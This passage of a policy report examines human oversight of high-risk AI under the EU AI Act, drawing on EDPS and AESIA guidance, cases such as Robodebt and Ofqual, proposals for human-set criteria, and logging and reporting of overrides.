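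The company can reasonably argue that a search tool with an engineer in between is informative. The argument weakens if engineers routinely copy the tool's answers without opening the specification, because a wrong answer then reaches the valve almost as directly as it would from the automatic system.

The Commission can't settle this conclusively, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, about seven weeks before the EU adopted the amendment, and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). In the meantime, the company should write down why it considers its tool high-risk or not,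 as the IAPP advises.

Article 14 doesn't apply directly to AI in railway signalling, because EU railway law is in Section B of Annex I. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts certain later rules for Section B products. A log like the one Lecomte and Germain propose could still help with railway approval, but any legal duty to let engineers override the AI would come mainly through railway law.

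### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the amendment postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

| Date | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | Uses listed in Annex III | The water company's valve control |
| August 2, 2028 | AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | AI in a medical device that needs outside certification |

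ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) gives traffic management infrastructure as an example for the earlier date and vehicle safety components for the later one. But vehicle law is also in Section B, so Article 14 won't apply directly to those components.

Even for other Annex I products, Article 14 may not apply in full. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equal or better protection.

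According to SAIG, high-risk systems already in service on the starting date are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private water company that installed its valve control in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. Replacing the model to fix its errors about test pressures might count as a substantial modification, which gives the company a reason to delay the repair.

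### Why a right to override may go unused

The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, published its 2025 analysis as practical advice rather than legal interpretation. In it, the EDPS argues that organisations often wrongly assume that the people overseeing a system have real authority and usable controls.

Its example of missing authority is the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020 to adjust students' grades according to their schools' past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. A right to override individual grades would not have solved the problem, because the fault lay in a rule that affected whole schools.

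The EDPS returns to Poland's job-seeker profiling as an example of missing controls. Managers discouraged changes, and the advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override a classification. The system also presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. On paper, Articles 14 and 26 address most of these problems.

They do less about an overseer's incentives. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, enough information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, failed the last condition. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many issued them without a proper check.

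The EDPS also cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The water company's engineer may also feel pushed to put the company first if a lower limit means weak water pressure and customer complaints. Article 26 requires "necessary support", which could include protecting the engineer from that influence, but it doesn't explicitly require such protection.

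A right to override can expose the person who holds it to blame. If the pipe bursts at 14 bar, the company can point out that the engineer was free to change the setting. The EDPS therefore wants investigators to look at design, workload and procedures before they blame the operator.

### What the Spanish guide adds

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, turns Article 14 into more specific steps in a non-binding guide that predates the amendment. For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many actions. In its insulin pump example, the AI proposes a dose, and a doctor approves or adjusts it before the patient loads the pump.

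This works for one patient's next dose, but an official who has to approve 100 welfare applications in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. Robodebt shows what can happen when speed matters more than accuracy. The deployer chooses how much autonomy the system gets, so it should work out how many decisions its staff can properly check.

AESIA also suggests testing people with planted errors. The provider would build a "forced error" mode into the system, and the deployer would use it in testing and training. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could cause a real one.

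That is a sensible precaution for insulin, but people may be more alert during a test than during normal work. The EDPS describes how airport security avoids this problem. Software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable times and immediately shows the screener whether they caught the threat. Missing a fictional threat endangers no one. The water company could similarly mix invented pipes into the engineer's queue, provided that their settings can't reach a real valve.

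### Setting the criteria instead of watching the output

Lehle and Kaesmayr argue in *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* that more training or a better interface can't fully fix oversight by monitoring, because people pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable. They propose "non-delegable junctures", stages at which people must set the criteria themselves. A stage qualifies if handing it to an AI would destroy the standard by which people judge it.

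They identify three such stages in qualitative content analysis. Researchers choose the concepts that matter in their field, decide which categories to sort the texts into, and discuss the finished categories with colleagues or the people they are studying. An AI may propose a category, but a researcher has to accept, change or reject it, because researchers must be able to defend the category by argument.

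The software would enforce these stages. An AI couldn't consult a version of the field's concepts until a person had approved it, and the AI that sorts the texts couldn't start without a record of the discussion. Both AIs could read the approved material but not edit it. Each step would leave a record of who or what performed it and which version it used. The record wouldn't depend on the AI's explanation of its own reasoning, which may be inaccurate.

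For a permit checker, the equivalent might be requiring the building official to approve every rule before the software can use it. A software engineer could then no longer raise the riser limit just to stop complaints. Before the checker flagged any indoor work, Seattle would have had to decide whether such work needs a topographic survey.

If each approval took half an hour, the official would spend 100 to 125 hours on the 200 to 250 checks that Clariti considers typical, and would have to approve each later change as well. Lehle and Kaesmayr present no evidence on how their design affects people's work and haven't examined how well it scales. They also say people must identify the right stages again for each field.

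The main weakness is that an official can approve a rule without reading it. An official with 250 AI-drafted rules to approve could become as inattentive as a reviewer with 250 findings. But the official would check each rule only once, instead of on every plan, and so would have more time to read it.

*TACT* (2026), another procedure for qualitative analysis, makes careless approval harder. Researchers must code a blind sample of the texts themselves before they approve the categories, and they later compare the AI's work with their own coding of a separate sample. A building official could similarly decide ten past cases about stairs by hand before approving the stair rule.

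*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reserves some engineering decisions for an authorised person and requires a record of that person's acceptance before anyone releases the AI's work. But it notes that "human authority does not imply human correctness".

Approving the criteria also can't replace the override in Article 14, which requires oversight while the system is in use. The AI could miscount the risers even if the riser rule is worded perfectly. Lehle and Kaesmayr accept this, since they offer their design as a complement to monitoring and do not claim that it satisfies the Act on its own.

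### Recording overrides and learning from them

After the engineer corrects 15 bar to 10, someone still has to stop the AI from repeating the mistake on the next pipe. The Act only partly addresses this. Article 26 requires the deployer to keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, of at least six months. Six months would be too short for the water company because pipes last for decades.

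Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the engineer to give a reason for the override or to record whether it was a correction, a ruling or a waiver. AESIA recommends logging both the action the system proposed and the one the person finally took, here "15 bar" and "10 bar". That log is useful, but it wouldn't show why the engineer made the change.

The deployer must pass relevant information from its monitoring to the provider. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk, it must also tell the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. A correction to one pipe might not meet that threshold. If the engineer found that the AI regularly mistook test pressures for operating limits, the company would probably have to report the problem and stop using the system.

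This duty could discourage companies from keeping good records. A detailed log of overrides makes it harder for a company to claim it had no reason to suspect a risk, so a cautious manager might prefer that engineers leave the reason field blank. A regulator could counter this by treating missing reasons as a sign of poor oversight.

The two articles also don't require the deployer to send every override to the provider. Nor do they require anyone to retrain the model on overrides or run a regression test after a repair. It is good that they don't require automatic retraining, because many of the hospital overrides were mistakes. The EDPS recommends a more careful process, in which reviewers sample decisions and use their findings to improve the system and the operators' training. It also recommends giving affected people a way to report errors. The water company could write such a process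 into its contract and require the provider to rerun the AI on a set of pipes with known limits after every repair.
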